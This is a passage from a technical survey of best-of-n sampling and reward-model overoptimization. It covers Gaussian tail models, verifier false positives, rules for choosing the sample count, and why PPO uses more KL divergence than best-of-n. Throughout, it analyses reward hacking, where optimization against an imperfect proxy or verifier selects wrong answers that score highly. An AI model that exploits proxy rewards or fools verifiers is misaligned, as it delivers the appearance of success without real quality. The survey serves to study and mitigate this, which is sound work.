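For Gaussian scores, the group with the larger standard deviation dominates in the limit, whatever the means. The critical phase therefore requires the two groups to have identical distributions, and Yano and colleagues expect it to be very rare in practice. The critical phase is much easier to reach with exponential tails. If both tails fall like exp(−u) and correct answers score one unit higher, the ratio f_c/f_w is e at every high score. A policy with p = 0.3 then levels off at a success rate of 54%, the same kind of plateau that exponential error produces.

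The start of the curve depends on something else. Let a be the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one. Two draws are both correct with probability p², and include one of each kind with probability 2p(1 − p), in which case best-of-2 succeeds with probability a. The change from n = 1 to n = 2 is therefore

p² + 2p(1 − p)a − p = p(1 − p)(2a − 1).

The first extra sample helps if pairwise accuracy is above one half, even if the incorrect answers have the heavier upper tail. Combining the two conditions gives four patterns.

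| First extra sample | Limit | Gaussian condition | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 1 | μ_c > μ_w, σ_c > σ_w | Steady improvement |
| Helps | 0 | μ_c > μ_w, σ_c < σ_w | Rise, then fall |
| Hurts | 1 | μ_c < μ_w, σ_c > σ_w | Fall, then rise |
| Hurts | 0 | μ_c < μ_w, σ_c < σ_w | Steady decline |

The curves in the last column are exact for Gaussian scores with unequal standard deviations. In that case, the log odds of a correct answer at score u are quadratic in u, so m(u) changes direction only once, and the best-of-n curve cannot change direction more often than m(u). For other distributions, the curves can have extra changes of direction in between.

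### The crossover for Gaussian scores

Reward models usually give correct answers higher scores on average. If incorrect answers also have a wider spread, success rises and then falls. To leading order, the best of n Gaussian scores is μ + σ√(2 ln n). The two maxima are equal when

μ_c + σ_c√(2 ln n) = μ_w + σ_w√(2 ln n),

so √(2 ln n) = (μ_c − μ_w)/(σ_w − σ_c), and

n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

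With a mean gap of 1 and standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for incorrect ones, this is exp(1/0.18), or about 260. The formula is extremely sensitive to the difference between the standard deviations, because that difference is squared in the denominator of the exponent.

| Standard deviation of incorrect scores | n* |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 1.2 | 270,000 |
| 1.3 | 260 |
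| 1.4 | 23 |
| 1.5 | 7 |

Suppose a developer estimates the two standard deviations from 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. The estimated difference of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.12. Moving the difference by one standard error in each direction gives values of n* from 18 to more than 2 million.

Even with exact parameters, n* is only a rough scale. Yano and colleagues describe it as the point where the highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct score, not as the n with the highest success rate. The success rates below are not from the paper. They come from numerical integration for the example above with p = 0.5.

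| n | 1 | 5 | 15 | 100 | 260 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 69% | 71% | 68% | 64% | 57% | 51% | 43% |

The best n is about 15, far below n*. Success starts to fall well before the maxima are level, because extra samples begin to reach scores where m(u) is lower. Here m(u) peaks at a score of 2.45, which about 5% of responses exceed.

The formula also underestimates the crossover itself, giving 260 when the two maxima are equally likely to win at n of about 3,500, mainly because √(2 ln n) overstates the best score at these sample sizes. In the paper's simulations with Gaussian scores, all four patterns appeared as predicted and n* agreed well with the observed peak, but the example shows that this agreement does not hold for every choice of parameters. Stopping at 260 instead of 15 causes a moderate loss here, of 7 percentage points.

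### How slowly the remaining failures disappear

A perfect selector's failure rate falls exponentially, roughly like exp(−np). With Gaussian scores, a reward model's failure rate falls much more slowly even when correct answers have the heavier tail. Write r = σ_c/σ_w, with r above 1. The best correct score is near σ_c√(2 ln n), and one incorrect answer exceeds it with probability of about

exp(−σ_c² × 2 ln n / (2σ_w²)) = n^(−r²).

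With about n incorrect answers in the pool, the failure rate falls roughly as n^(1 − r²). An appendix derives this exponent and the correction terms. The main text gives a different exponent, 2(1 − r), because it applies the limit law for maxima before that law is accurate. For r = 1.3, the two exponents are −0.69 and −0.60.

If the standard deviations are equal, the exponent is zero and only the correction terms remain. With p = 0.5 and a mean gap of one standard deviation, the failure rate is about 3% at n = 1,000 and still about 0.5% at n = 1,000,000. A perfect selector's failure rate is already below 0.1% at n = 10.

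Yano and colleagues checked the rate on simulated Gaussian scores, and the main-text formula matched the simulations well. They did not fit the exponent to scores from real reward models, where differences in p between problems would also affect the average curve.

### Scores from real reward models

The paper's real scores come from six reward models applied to an existing collection of 10,000 responses to each of 2,878 problem–model pairs, covering mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming. The paper summarizes the scores for three combinations of benchmark and language model, which gives 18 comparisons with six reward models. Correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16.

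When counted by individual problem, 71% of cases met the Gaussian condition for success to rise and then fall. By subtraction from the paper's figures, 18% met the condition for steady improvement, 10% for steady decline and 1% for a fall and then a rise. Taken literally, the model therefore predicts that success eventually goes to zero in about four out of five cases.

Average accuracy over all problems still rose between n = 32 and n = 8,192 for the four reward models with full figures in the paper. It rose from 33.5% to 39.5% for the best and from 31.5% to 34.3% for the worst. The four exclude RAMO, a reward model for which the paper reports especially frequent reward hacking. For some combinations of benchmark and language model, average accuracy levelled off or fell as n grew. On the problems the paper classes as reward hacking, the best model's accuracy stayed near 16% up to n = 512,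 then fell to 5% at n = 8,192.

That final drop is hard to interpret. Each estimate at n = 8,192 comes from a pool of 10,000 responses, so it depends on the few top-scoring responses to each problem. If the researchers picked the subset by its accuracy at the largest n, chance alone would produce part of the drop.

Many crossovers may lie beyond n = 8,192, which would explain part of the gap between prediction and average. Another reason for the gap is that variance is a poor measure of the upper tail. In 12 of the 18 comparisons, the scores of incorrect answers were skewed to the left, so some of their extra variance came from very low scores, which best-of-n never selects. For one of the 8-billion-parameter reward models, a Gaussian passed a goodness-of-fit test on 41% of problems for correct answers but only 9% for incorrect ones. A skewed version of the Gaussian passed on 56% for correct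 answers and 41% for incorrect ones.

The crossover formula magnifies such errors. For a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, the paper's averages on one mathematics benchmark imply an n* of about 13 for answers by Llama 3 8B and more than 10⁵⁰ for answers by Pythia 12B (this calculation is not in the paper).

A direct count of correct answers among the top-scoring responses suggests that heavy incorrect tails are less common. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of responses was less accurate than the average response in only 6 of the 65 model-task combinations. All six involved MBPP+, a set of short Python problems. In one of them, with Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy showed a statistically supported rise and fall, with a peak at n = 2 and a loss of 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. In three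 others, accuracy fell from the first extra sample, with losses between 7.6 and 17.1 points. The study had too few responses per prompt to detect problems in the top 1% of scores.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues had already observed a decline at larger n in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They trained a 6-billion-parameter model to predict whether a solution to a grade-school math problem was correct. When they used it to rank solutions, accuracy rose up to 400 solutions per problem and then fell. They suggested that a longer search eventually finds adversarial solutions that fool the verifier. In the tail model, a wider spread of scores among ordinary wrong answers is enough to cause the decline, without a special class of adversarial solutions. The researchers also found that a small verifier paired with a large generator worked better than the reverse, and inferred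 that verifiers may often rely on coarse heuristics. Such heuristics could give some wrong answers very high scores, but the accuracy curve alone is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Verifiers that accept or reject

A unit test does not rank programs. It accepts or rejects each one, so a developer can keep sampling until one passes. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and a share f of incorrect ones. The first accepted answer is then correct with probability

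p / (p + (1 − p)f),

however many attempts it took. On a single task, extra attempts therefore raise the success rate towards this ceiling and never lower it. This is a version of the critical phase, because all accepted answers tie for the top score.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on two sets of programming tasks. They used each benchmark's original unit tests as the verifier and a much larger set of hidden tests as the gold label. Weaker models had lower ceilings because more of their accepted programs failed the hidden tests. Many of them could not match one attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

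They also found that the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones rises with the number of attempts, although each attempt on a task is independent of the last. This happens because easy tasks produce an accepted answer within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where false positives are more common. Their theoretical model has two kinds of task, with parameters measured for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama solves easy tasks (58% of tasks) with probability 0.87 per attempt and hard ones with probability 0.13, and the tests accept a quarter of wrong programs. The table follows from these values.

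| Attempts allowed | Correct program | Wrong program | No program | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% | 44.9 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% | 47.2 |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% | 46.1 |
| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% | 43.2 |

The success rate never falls. Only the last column declines, because it subtracts as much for a wrong program as it adds for a correct one and counts returning nothing as zero. This decline has a different cause from the one in the tail model, where best-of-n replaces correct answers with wrong ones. Here, extra attempts replace "no answer" with answers that are increasingly likely to be wrong.

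In experiments with real programs, Stroebl and colleagues found that when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they plotted. With smaller penalties, the best number varied widely, because false positives increased sharply with the number of attempts for some models and only gradually for others. The researchers could not explain that difference.

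A verifier's error rate also depends on the model that writes the answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. This is compatible with the finding that stronger models have fewer false positives, because that finding concerns the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong, not the fraction of wrong answers that are accepted. Suppose a weak model is right half the time and 10% of its wrong answers pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 30% of its wrong answers pass. Wrong answers then make up 9% of the weak model's accepted answers and 3% of the strong model's. Because the pass rate for wrong answers can change with the generator, a developer who changes the generator has to measure the verifier's errors again. More judges may not help, since the same paper finds that adding judges with shared blind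 spots can increase the number of wrong answers accepted.

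## Choosing the number of samples when gold reward eventually falls

If gold reward rises and then falls as n increases, the best n for best-of-n sampling is the one at the peak, and a covariance determines where the peak is.

### The condition at the peak

Let v be a response's quantile by proxy score. Best-of-n gives v the density n vⁿ⁻¹, whose logarithm changes with n at the rate 1/n + ln v. If we treat n as continuous, expected gold reward therefore changes at the rate

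E_n[V (ln v + 1/n)] = Cov_n(V, ln v),

where the subscript n marks averages under best-of-n. The two sides are equal because ln v averages −1/n. At a peak, the covariance of gold reward with the log quantile is zero. Khalaf and colleagues state the same condition as an integral.

The term 1/n + ln v changes sign at v = exp(−1/n), which is close to 1 − 1/n. Raising n slightly from 100 therefore moves probability from responses below the 99th percentile to those above it. Gold reward rises only if the top 1% has a higher weighted average gold reward than the responses that lose probability.

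In a toy example from the same paper, gold reward is proportional to v¹²(1 − v), which peaks at the 92nd percentile. Expected gold reward is then proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)), which is largest at n = √(12 × 13) ≈ 12.5. If we scale the highest gold reward to 1, the expected value is 0.19 at n = 1, 0.68 at both n = 12 and n = 13, and 0.32 at n = 80.

### When a decline is inevitable

Khalaf and colleagues say that inference-time reward hacking occurs if there is a setting past which true reward always stays below its value at that setting, while proxy reward and KL divergence keep rising. They call the largest such setting the hacking threshold. But if true reward falls steadily after its peak, every later setting also qualifies, so they must mean the smallest one, which is the peak.

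They predict the shape of the curve from the slope of gold reward at the two ends of the quantile scale. The slope at the top does determine how the curve ends. For large n, expected gold reward is about m(1) − m′(1)/n, so if m is falling at the top quantile, expected gold reward must eventually fall as n grows.

How the curve begins depends on the covariance over all responses, not just on the slope at the lowest quantiles. Suppose gold reward rises from 0 to 1 over the lowest tenth of quantiles and then falls evenly to 0 at the top. The paper's classification predicts an initial improvement, but expected gold reward drops from 0.50 at n = 1 to 0.37 at n = 2.

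### HedgeTune and Best-of-Poisson

HedgeTune, the procedure that Khalaf and colleagues propose, solves the covariance condition numerically:

1. Collect responses from the reference policy, with a proxy score and a gold score for each.
2. Replace each proxy score with its quantile in the sample.
3. For a trial value of n, add up gold score × (1/n + ln v) × n vⁿ⁻¹ over the responses.
4. Adjust n by bisection or Newton's method until the sum is zero, then round to a whole number.

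The procedure requires gold labels but not access to the language model's probabilities. The paper suggests getting the labels once, from a stronger model or an expensive reward model.

The sum can also be zero at a minimum. If gold reward is v − v³⁰ + v¹⁰⁰⁰, the expected gold reward of best-of-n peaks at 0.70 at n = 6, falls to 0.29 near n = 168, and then rises towards 1. Bisection between 50 and 1,000 would return 168, the worst n in that range. The estimator that Nakano and colleagues used for WebGPT avoids this mistake because it computes the whole curve from the same labels, so a developer can look for the highest point.

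Estimating the gold reward of best-of-n sampling requires many labels when n is large. For one prompt with M labelled responses, the estimate is about as precise as an average of 2M/n ordinary labels (this calculation is not in the paper). With 12,600 responses and n = 1,000, that is about 25 labels.

The same paper introduces Best-of-Poisson, which draws 1 + K samples, where K is a Poisson variable with mean μ, and returns the highest-scoring one. The returned sample's quantile is below v with probability v exp(−μ(1 − v)), so its density is (1 + μv) exp(−μ(1 − v)). This density is very close to an exponential tilt of the quantile. For a given win rate by proxy score, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence exceeds the minimum by at most 0.007 nats. When it matches best-of-2's win rate of 66.7%, its KL divergence is 0.173 nats instead of 0.193, but it draws 2.36 samples on average instead of 2.

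Khalaf and colleagues call Best-of-Poisson an approximation to KL-regularized reinforcement learning. This is true only if proxy scores are uniformly distributed, because KL-regularized training reweights responses according to their proxy scores, whereas Best-of-Poisson uses the quantiles of those scores.

One synthetic test used 60,000 generated summaries of a single Reddit post and a proxy that reversed the true order of the best responses. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, the error was mild, because the response the proxy scored highest was still better than about 95% of the responses. Even then, a tuned method that picks less greedily among the samples beat best-of-n by 10% from about n = 50.

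They also trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs. Gold reward fell more clearly with noisy labels and with less data. In some runs it fell from the first extra sample, so the best n was 1. In others it fell or stayed flat and then rose at large n, a pattern they call reward grokking. A search that stopped at the first peak would miss this later rise.

### Softening the choice within a pool

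The less greedy method in that test is soft best-of-n, which Verdun and colleagues introduced in 2025. Like the sampler that Halder and Pehlevan analyse, it picks response i from a pool of n with probability proportional to exp(λUᵢ). It multiplies the reference probability of response y by the average, over the n − 1 other draws, of

n exp(λU(y)) / (exp(λU(y)) + Σ exp(λUᵢ)).

*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* bounds the resulting KL divergence in terms of n and λ. A simple bound of this kind follows from the formula. If scores lie between 0 and R, the sum is at least n − 1, so

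KL ≤ ln n − ln(1 + (n − 1) exp(−λR)).

This bound never exceeds λR, however many samples the developer draws. With λR = 3 and n = 1,000, the bound is 2.98 nats, while ordinary best-of-1,000 has a divergence of 5.91 nats.

At a fixed λ, soft best-of-n approaches the exponential tilt as n grows. Let w be the factor by which the tilt multiplies a response's probability, and let C = E₀[w²]. By Jensen's inequality, the KL divergence of the tilt from soft best-of-n is at most ln(1 + (C − 1)/n). For Gaussian scores, C is exp(2KL), where KL is the tilt's divergence from the base policy. If that divergence is 3 nats, C is about 403, and 4,000 samples are enough to bring the divergence of the tilt from soft best-of-n below 0.1 nats.

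For a given pool size, gold reward peaks at the λ where the covariance of gold and proxy scores within each pool, averaged over pools, is zero. Each pool's covariance weights responses by their selection probabilities. Khalaf and colleagues give the overall covariance in their main text, but derive the correct version in their appendix. The overall covariance also includes variation between pools, which λ cannot change, since it only affects which response is selected within a pool and has no effect when the pool contains one response.

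Tuning λ in a large pool does not always match the peak gold reward of best-of-n. In the earlier example with a refusal, a correct answer and an overrated wrong answer, the best tilt has a gold reward of 0.472, while best-of-3 reaches 0.604. A developer may therefore have to tune both n and λ.

*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* also bounds regret, the gap between the highest attainable gold reward and the reward that the method achieves. It measures the proxy's error X by

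(1/λ) ln E₀[exp(λX²)],

which is the mean squared error when λ is near 0 and approaches the largest squared error as λ grows. Suppose the proxy is off by 1 on one response in a thousand and exact on the rest. The measure is then 0.001 for very small λ, 0.31 at λ = 10, and close to 1 for very large λ. The paper finds that smoothing helps most when the proxy is poor. Part of its case is a comparison of upper bounds, and a lower bound on regret for soft best-of-n does not by itself prove that its actual regret is lower.

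### Coverage against error

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* how close best-of-n can get to a good comparator policy π* when only the proxy's mean squared error, ε², is known. Drawing more samples makes the pool more likely to contain a response as good as the comparator's, but it also exposes the selection to more of the proxy's errors.

A short derivation, simpler than the paper's analysis, shows both effects. Let rewards lie between 0 and R. If a policy multiplies the reference probabilities by w, its average error is at most ε√E₀[w²] by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For best-of-n, w is at most n and averages 1, so this bound is at most ε√n. For the comparator π*, the bound is ε√C, where C is now the average of w².

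Now suppose π* never multiplies a probability by more than M. If we accept each draw with probability w/M, accepted draws have exactly the distribution π*, and each draw has a 1/M chance of acceptance. The highest-scoring draw scores at least as well as any accepted one. Best-of-n can therefore fall short of the comparator's proxy reward by at most R exp(−n/M), and

regret ≤ R exp(−n/M) + ε√C + ε√n.

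A comparator that draws evenly from the best 1% of responses has M = C = 100. The table uses R = 1 and ε = 0.01.

| n | Missing good responses | Comparator's error | Best-of-n's error | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 360 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

The bound is lowest near n = 360. At n = 10,000 it is uninformative, because it is at least 1 and regret cannot exceed 1. Actual gold reward may peak at a different n, because the bound covers the worst proxy with this mean squared error. Rare errors can come close to that worst case. Suppose the proxy overrates one response in n by ε√n and is exact on the rest. Its mean squared error is still ε², but if the overrated responses have the highest proxy scores, best-of-n returns one of them 63% of the time.

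Huang and colleagues prove that any algorithm has regret of at least ¼ε√C, or 0.025 in the example, for some true reward, proxy and comparator. When M is comparable to C, best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best possible worst-case rate, up to logarithmic factors.

The guarantee weakens when a comparator has a moderate C but multiplies a few probabilities by very large factors. At most a share C/M of the comparator's responses have factors above M. Replacing the exponential term with this share, and ignoring logarithmic factors, gives RC/n + ε√n. The minimum over n is proportional to (RCε²)^(1/3), which shrinks more slowly than ε√C as the proxy improves. On this measure, best-of-n is suboptimal even with the best n.

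An alternative algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, penalizes E₀[w²], the quantity that multiplies the proxy's error. Maximizing E₀[wU] − (b/2)E₀[w²] makes w equal to (U − ν)/b, or zero where that is negative, with ν chosen so that w averages 1. A response's weight w grows in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cutoff ν, and never exceeds a fixed limit. The algorithm samples from this policy by accepting or rejecting draws. With a suitable b, it has optimal regret, and drawing more samples does not eventually reduce gold reward. That b depends on ε and C, which the developer usually does not know.

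### A different verdict under win rate

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) argues that whether best-of-n is suboptimal depends on the measure of success. The paper replaces mean true reward with the win rate by true reward, and measures the proxy's error by the share of response pairs it ranks wrongly instead of by squared error. Rescaling the proxy changes neither these measures nor the response that best-of-n selects. Under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal.

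The paper makes the earlier theorem less relevant to open-ended tasks, where developers usually have only comparisons, but does not contradict it, because the theorem concerns a different objective. For right-or-wrong tasks, Huang and colleagues had already found tuned best-of-n to be optimal. Sriraman and Block add that in the earlier paper's experiments, tuned best-of-n was mostly either more accurate than the more complicated algorithm or needed fewer samples.

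Too large an n still does harm. The earlier proxy, which is perfect except that it ranks the worst 1% of responses above all the others, gets 98% of pairs right. With this proxy, the win rate by gold reward is n/(n + 1) + 0.99ⁿ − 0.99, which peaks at 82% near n = 10, falls to 37% at n = 100 and is below 1% at n = 1,000. More generally, if the proxy ranks the worst fraction δ of responses above all the others and δ is small, the best n is about 1/√δ.

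Sriraman and Block remove the decline by penalizing any probability a response receives beyond M times its reference probability. If the penalty is strong enough to act as a cap, the policy with the highest proxy win rate picks at random from the top 1/M of responses by proxy reward. In the example, M = 10 gives a gold win rate of 86% in any large pool, which is higher than best-of-n's peak. They also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can be arbitrarily worse than their method on win rate.

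### Working without gold labels

Proxy scores alone don't determine which n maximizes gold reward. The same scores could come from a proxy equal to gold reward, in which case more samples always help, or from one equal to its negative, in which case n = 1 is best. Any rule for choosing n without gold reward labels therefore relies on an assumption about how proxy scores relate to gold reward.

The stopping rule in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* fits two Gaussians to the scores after at least 32 samples and assumes that the one with the higher mean describes the correct answers. If the other Gaussian is wider, the rule computes the crossover n*, the number of samples at which the best incorrect score should catch up with the best correct one. It stops once the number of samples reaches n* and returns the highest-scoring answer so far.

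Yano and colleagues tested the rule on up to 8,192 samples per problem. The table shows accuracy on the problems they class as reward hacking. Over all problems, the rule changed accuracy by between −0.1 and +0.7 percentage points for the four reward models in the table.

| Reward model | Fixed n = 32 | Fixed n = 8,192 | Up to 8,192, with stopping | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 15.8% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
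| Skywork 4B | 25.2% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork 8B | 15.7% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Allen Institute 8B | 19.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

The rule saves a useful amount of compute, but on these problems it recovers only 29% to 44% of the accuracy lost between n = 32 and n = 8,192. One likely reason is that it targets the crossover, which can occur well above the best n and is hard to estimate.

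The rule could misidentify the two groups and stop too early in only 1.4% of cases, those where correct answers have the lower mean but the wider spread. Requiring the two means to differ by at least 1 lowers this to 0.4% and keeps 81% of the cases where stopping should help.

Yu and colleagues assume instead that the proxy is unreliable on unusual responses. Their method, caution, trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the language model. The network's prediction error is large on responses unlike its training data, and caution subtracts a multiple of that error from the proxy score before selecting the highest-scoring response. Training requires prompts and generated responses but no gold labels.

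They trained the network only on grade-school mathematics and compared accuracy at the best n with accuracy at n = 512.

| Task | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

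The penalty raised the peak and reduced the decline on every task. But on the two harder tasks, ignoring the reward model worked better still, so avoiding a bad proxy accounted for much of the penalty's benefit there. Accuracy still declined after its peak, although the paper describes accuracy with caution as consistently improving with n.

Accuracy also depends on the weight given to the penalty. On grade-school mathematics at n = 512, it was 76.0% with a weight of 0.4 and 81.0% with 0.8. A developer would need some gold labels to choose the weight. The penalty can rule out an unusual but excellent answer, and it does little about a mistake that is common among ordinary responses.

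### What each rule needs

The guarantees in the table hold only under each paper's assumptions.

| Rule | What the developer must know | Guarantee | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| HedgeTune (Khalaf and colleagues) | Gold labels for many responses | Finds the peak if m(v) rises and then falls, given accurate labels | Several peaks, or too few labels near the top |
| Soft best-of-n (*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*) | A good λ for the pool size | Limited divergence, and a regret bound | A large pool can miss the peak of best-of-n |
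| Best-of-n with tuned n (Sriraman and Block) | Coverage and ranking error, or gold labels | Optimal worst-case win rate | n set too high |
| InferenceTimePessimism (Huang and colleagues) | A penalty matched to error and coverage | Optimal worst-case mean reward, no decline at large n | Can do badly on win rate |
| Penalty above M times the reference (Sriraman and Block) | A suitable M | Optimal worst-case win rate, no decline at large n | M too high for the proxy's errors |
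| Label-free stopping (Yano and colleagues) | Only scores, if the higher-scoring group is correct | None for real scores | Misidentified groups, or a peak well before n* |
| Caution (Yu and colleagues) | Typical responses and a penalty weight | Beats best-of-n in a simplified linear model | Common errors, and good but unusual answers |

A developer who only needs to choose among a few values of n can label only the winners. With 400 prompts and n = 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024, each pool of responses can include the previous one. Each fourfold increase in n then changes the winner with probability 3/4, so the comparison takes about 1,900 gold labels. For right-or-wrong answers, the standard error of each success rate is at most 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the larger declines in the tables above.

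## Why reinforcement learning spends more KL than best-of-n

The exponential tilt is the exact optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning, so no policy, including best-of-n, has a higher mean proxy reward at the same KL divergence. Yet Gao and colleagues found that policies trained with PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise gold reward and to reach the point where it starts to fall.

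The two methods differ mostly in how much proxy reward they gain at a given divergence. At equal proxy reward, they had broadly similar gold reward, so the main puzzle is why PPO raised the proxy reward so little per nat. The shortfall is larger in nats than in reward. If proxy reward grows in proportion to d, the square root of the divergence, a run that gains a third as much as the tilt at the same divergence needs nine times the divergence to achieve the same gain.

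The paper's intuitive explanation is that best-of-n searches close to the initial policy, so its KL divergence grows like log n, whereas each reinforcement learning step starts from the policy the previous step produced, so divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. But samples and steps are different units, and neither growth rate determines how much reward each method gains per nat of divergence.

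### Measuring the waste

The equation that proved the tilt optimal also gives an exact measure of wasted divergence. For any policy π, choose λ so that the tilted policy π_λ has the same mean proxy reward. Applying the equation to both policies and subtracting gives

KL(π‖π₀) = KL(π_λ‖π₀) + KL(π‖π_λ).

The first term on the right is the least divergence that can buy this proxy reward. The second is waste, at least as far as the proxy is concerned. With Gaussian scores, best-of-n wastes little:

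| n | KL of best-of-n | Least KL for the same proxy reward | Waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 5.25 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 0.9 |

A trained policy that is much less efficient than best-of-n must therefore be far from the tilt. The identity measures that distance but doesn't explain why it is large.

### Where the extra divergence can go

One possible reason is that training changes the policy in ways unrelated to reward. The divergence of a whole response is the sum of the average divergences at each token, so small changes at many tokens can add up. Suppose a typical answer has 50 places where the reference policy is equally likely to use either of two wordings, and the proxy gives both the same score. If the trained policy uses one wording 60% of the time, these choices alone add 1.0 nat of divergence. At 80% they add 9.6 nats, nearly the divergence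 of best-of-60,000, and at 100% they add 35 nats. Best-of-n doesn't add this divergence, because it never favours one wording over another with the same score.

Training can also concentrate probability on a few responses. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of any response by at most n, so its divergence stays below log n. A policy that always returns one text has a divergence equal to the negative log probability of that text under the reference policy, which is 200 nats for 200 tokens with an average log probability of −1 per token. If half of the reference policy's responses are correct and a checker gives them all the same score, a policy that keeps all the correct responses in their original proportions has a divergence of 0.69 nats. Always returning one of them earns the same proxy reward, but the divergence could be 200 nats.

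Ordinary gradient ascent can cause this kind of concentration even when the objective doesn't favor it. Suppose a wrong answer has probability 0.5, a common correct answer 0.4 and a rare correct answer 0.1, each with its own adjustable logit. The gradient of expected reward raises each correct answer's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the ratio of common to rare grows from 4 to 30 by the time 99% of answers are correct. The divergence is then 0.76 nats, though 0.64 would have been enough to reach the same accuracy. The excess is small here because there are only two correct answers. It could be far larger for texts with a huge number of acceptable versions.

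Uneven divergence across prompts is a weaker explanation, because the unevenness is efficient. When responses rarely repeat, best-of-n has the same divergence on every prompt, as Gui and colleagues point out in their BoNBoN paper. With a single KL penalty, the exact optimum of reinforcement learning diverges more on prompts with widely spread scores. If scores are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 on half of the prompts and 2 on the other half, this optimum gains 5% more average proxy reward than a policy with the same average divergence spread equally across prompts.

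Distributing divergence unevenly across prompts wastes some of it when the distribution doesn't follow the spread of scores. If all prompts have the same spread σ but training changes the policy on only a share s of them, the average gain is σ√(2s·KL), so the policy needs 1/s times as much divergence to reach the same gain as an even distribution would. For this alone to cause a tenfold waste, training would have to leave the policy unchanged on nine prompts in ten. Experimenters could check this by reporting the divergence for each prompt.

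Measurement error could also contribute to the gap. The formula for best-of-n can only overstate its KL divergence, which would make the gap look smaller, but estimates for trained policies can err in either direction.

### Training steps, penalties and early stopping

The lack of a KL penalty in the main PPO runs doesn't alone explain the wasted KL, because an unpenalized run can be perfectly efficient. In an idealized case, natural gradient ascent with a separate parameter for every response, the log probability of each response rises at a rate equal to its proxy reward U minus the current average. After time t, this process has multiplied each reference probability by exp(tU) and rescaled the results, so the policy is exactly the tilt with λ = t.

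For Gaussian scores, the KL divergence of this process is t²σ²/2. This grows with the square of training time, as in the experiments, even though the process wastes no KL, so quadratic growth doesn't imply inefficiency. It is, however, evidence against waste from random parameter noise, which would accumulate step by step and add divergence roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

Adding a KL penalty of strength 1/λ to the idealized process changes the tilt strength at time t from t to λ(1 − exp(−t/λ)). Training still passes through the same policies, but more and more slowly, as the tilt strength approaches λ. The penalty is therefore equivalent to early stopping here, and with or without it, proxy and gold reward depend only on the KL divergence reached.

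The experiments match half of this prediction. When Gao and colleagues strengthened the penalty, proxy reward rose at a given divergence, which suggests that unpenalized PPO had been wasting some divergence and that the penalty reduced the waste. But gold reward at a given divergence did not measurably change, so the gap between proxy and gold reward widened. A stronger penalty only made gold reward level off earlier.

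This result is hard to explain with a fixed m(u), the average gold reward at proxy score u. Where m(u) is still rising, a higher proxy reward should normally bring a higher gold reward. Either the penalty changed which responses the policy gave at each score, or it changed the spread of scores in a way that cancelled the benefit. In either case, a policy can raise the proxy more efficiently without raising gold reward more efficiently.

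PPO's objective also discourages large moves away from a recent version of the policy, which indirectly slows the growth of KL divergence from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues report that this seemed to lead to less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, but they don't know why. They mostly used default PPO settings and warn that the penalty result in particular could be sensitive to hyperparameters, so it is weak evidence that KL penalties are useless in general.

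### What the different fitted curves imply

With standard normal scores and a quadratic m(u), best-of-n and exact tilting have almost the same gold-reward curve. The same is true of any smooth m(u) that isn't too steep or too curved. Near n = 1,000, the mean best-of-n score is about 0.2 below the tilted mean of √2·d, and the variance is 0.12 instead of 1. Expanding m(u) around u = √2·d therefore gives

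best-of-n gold reward − tilted gold reward ≈ −0.2 m′(u) − 0.44 m″(u).

If m(u) has a slope of at most 0.5 and a curvature of at most 0.2 in magnitude, the two curves differ by less than 0.2. No such m(u) could make gold reward peak at about 6 nats of KL under one method and at several times that KL under the other.

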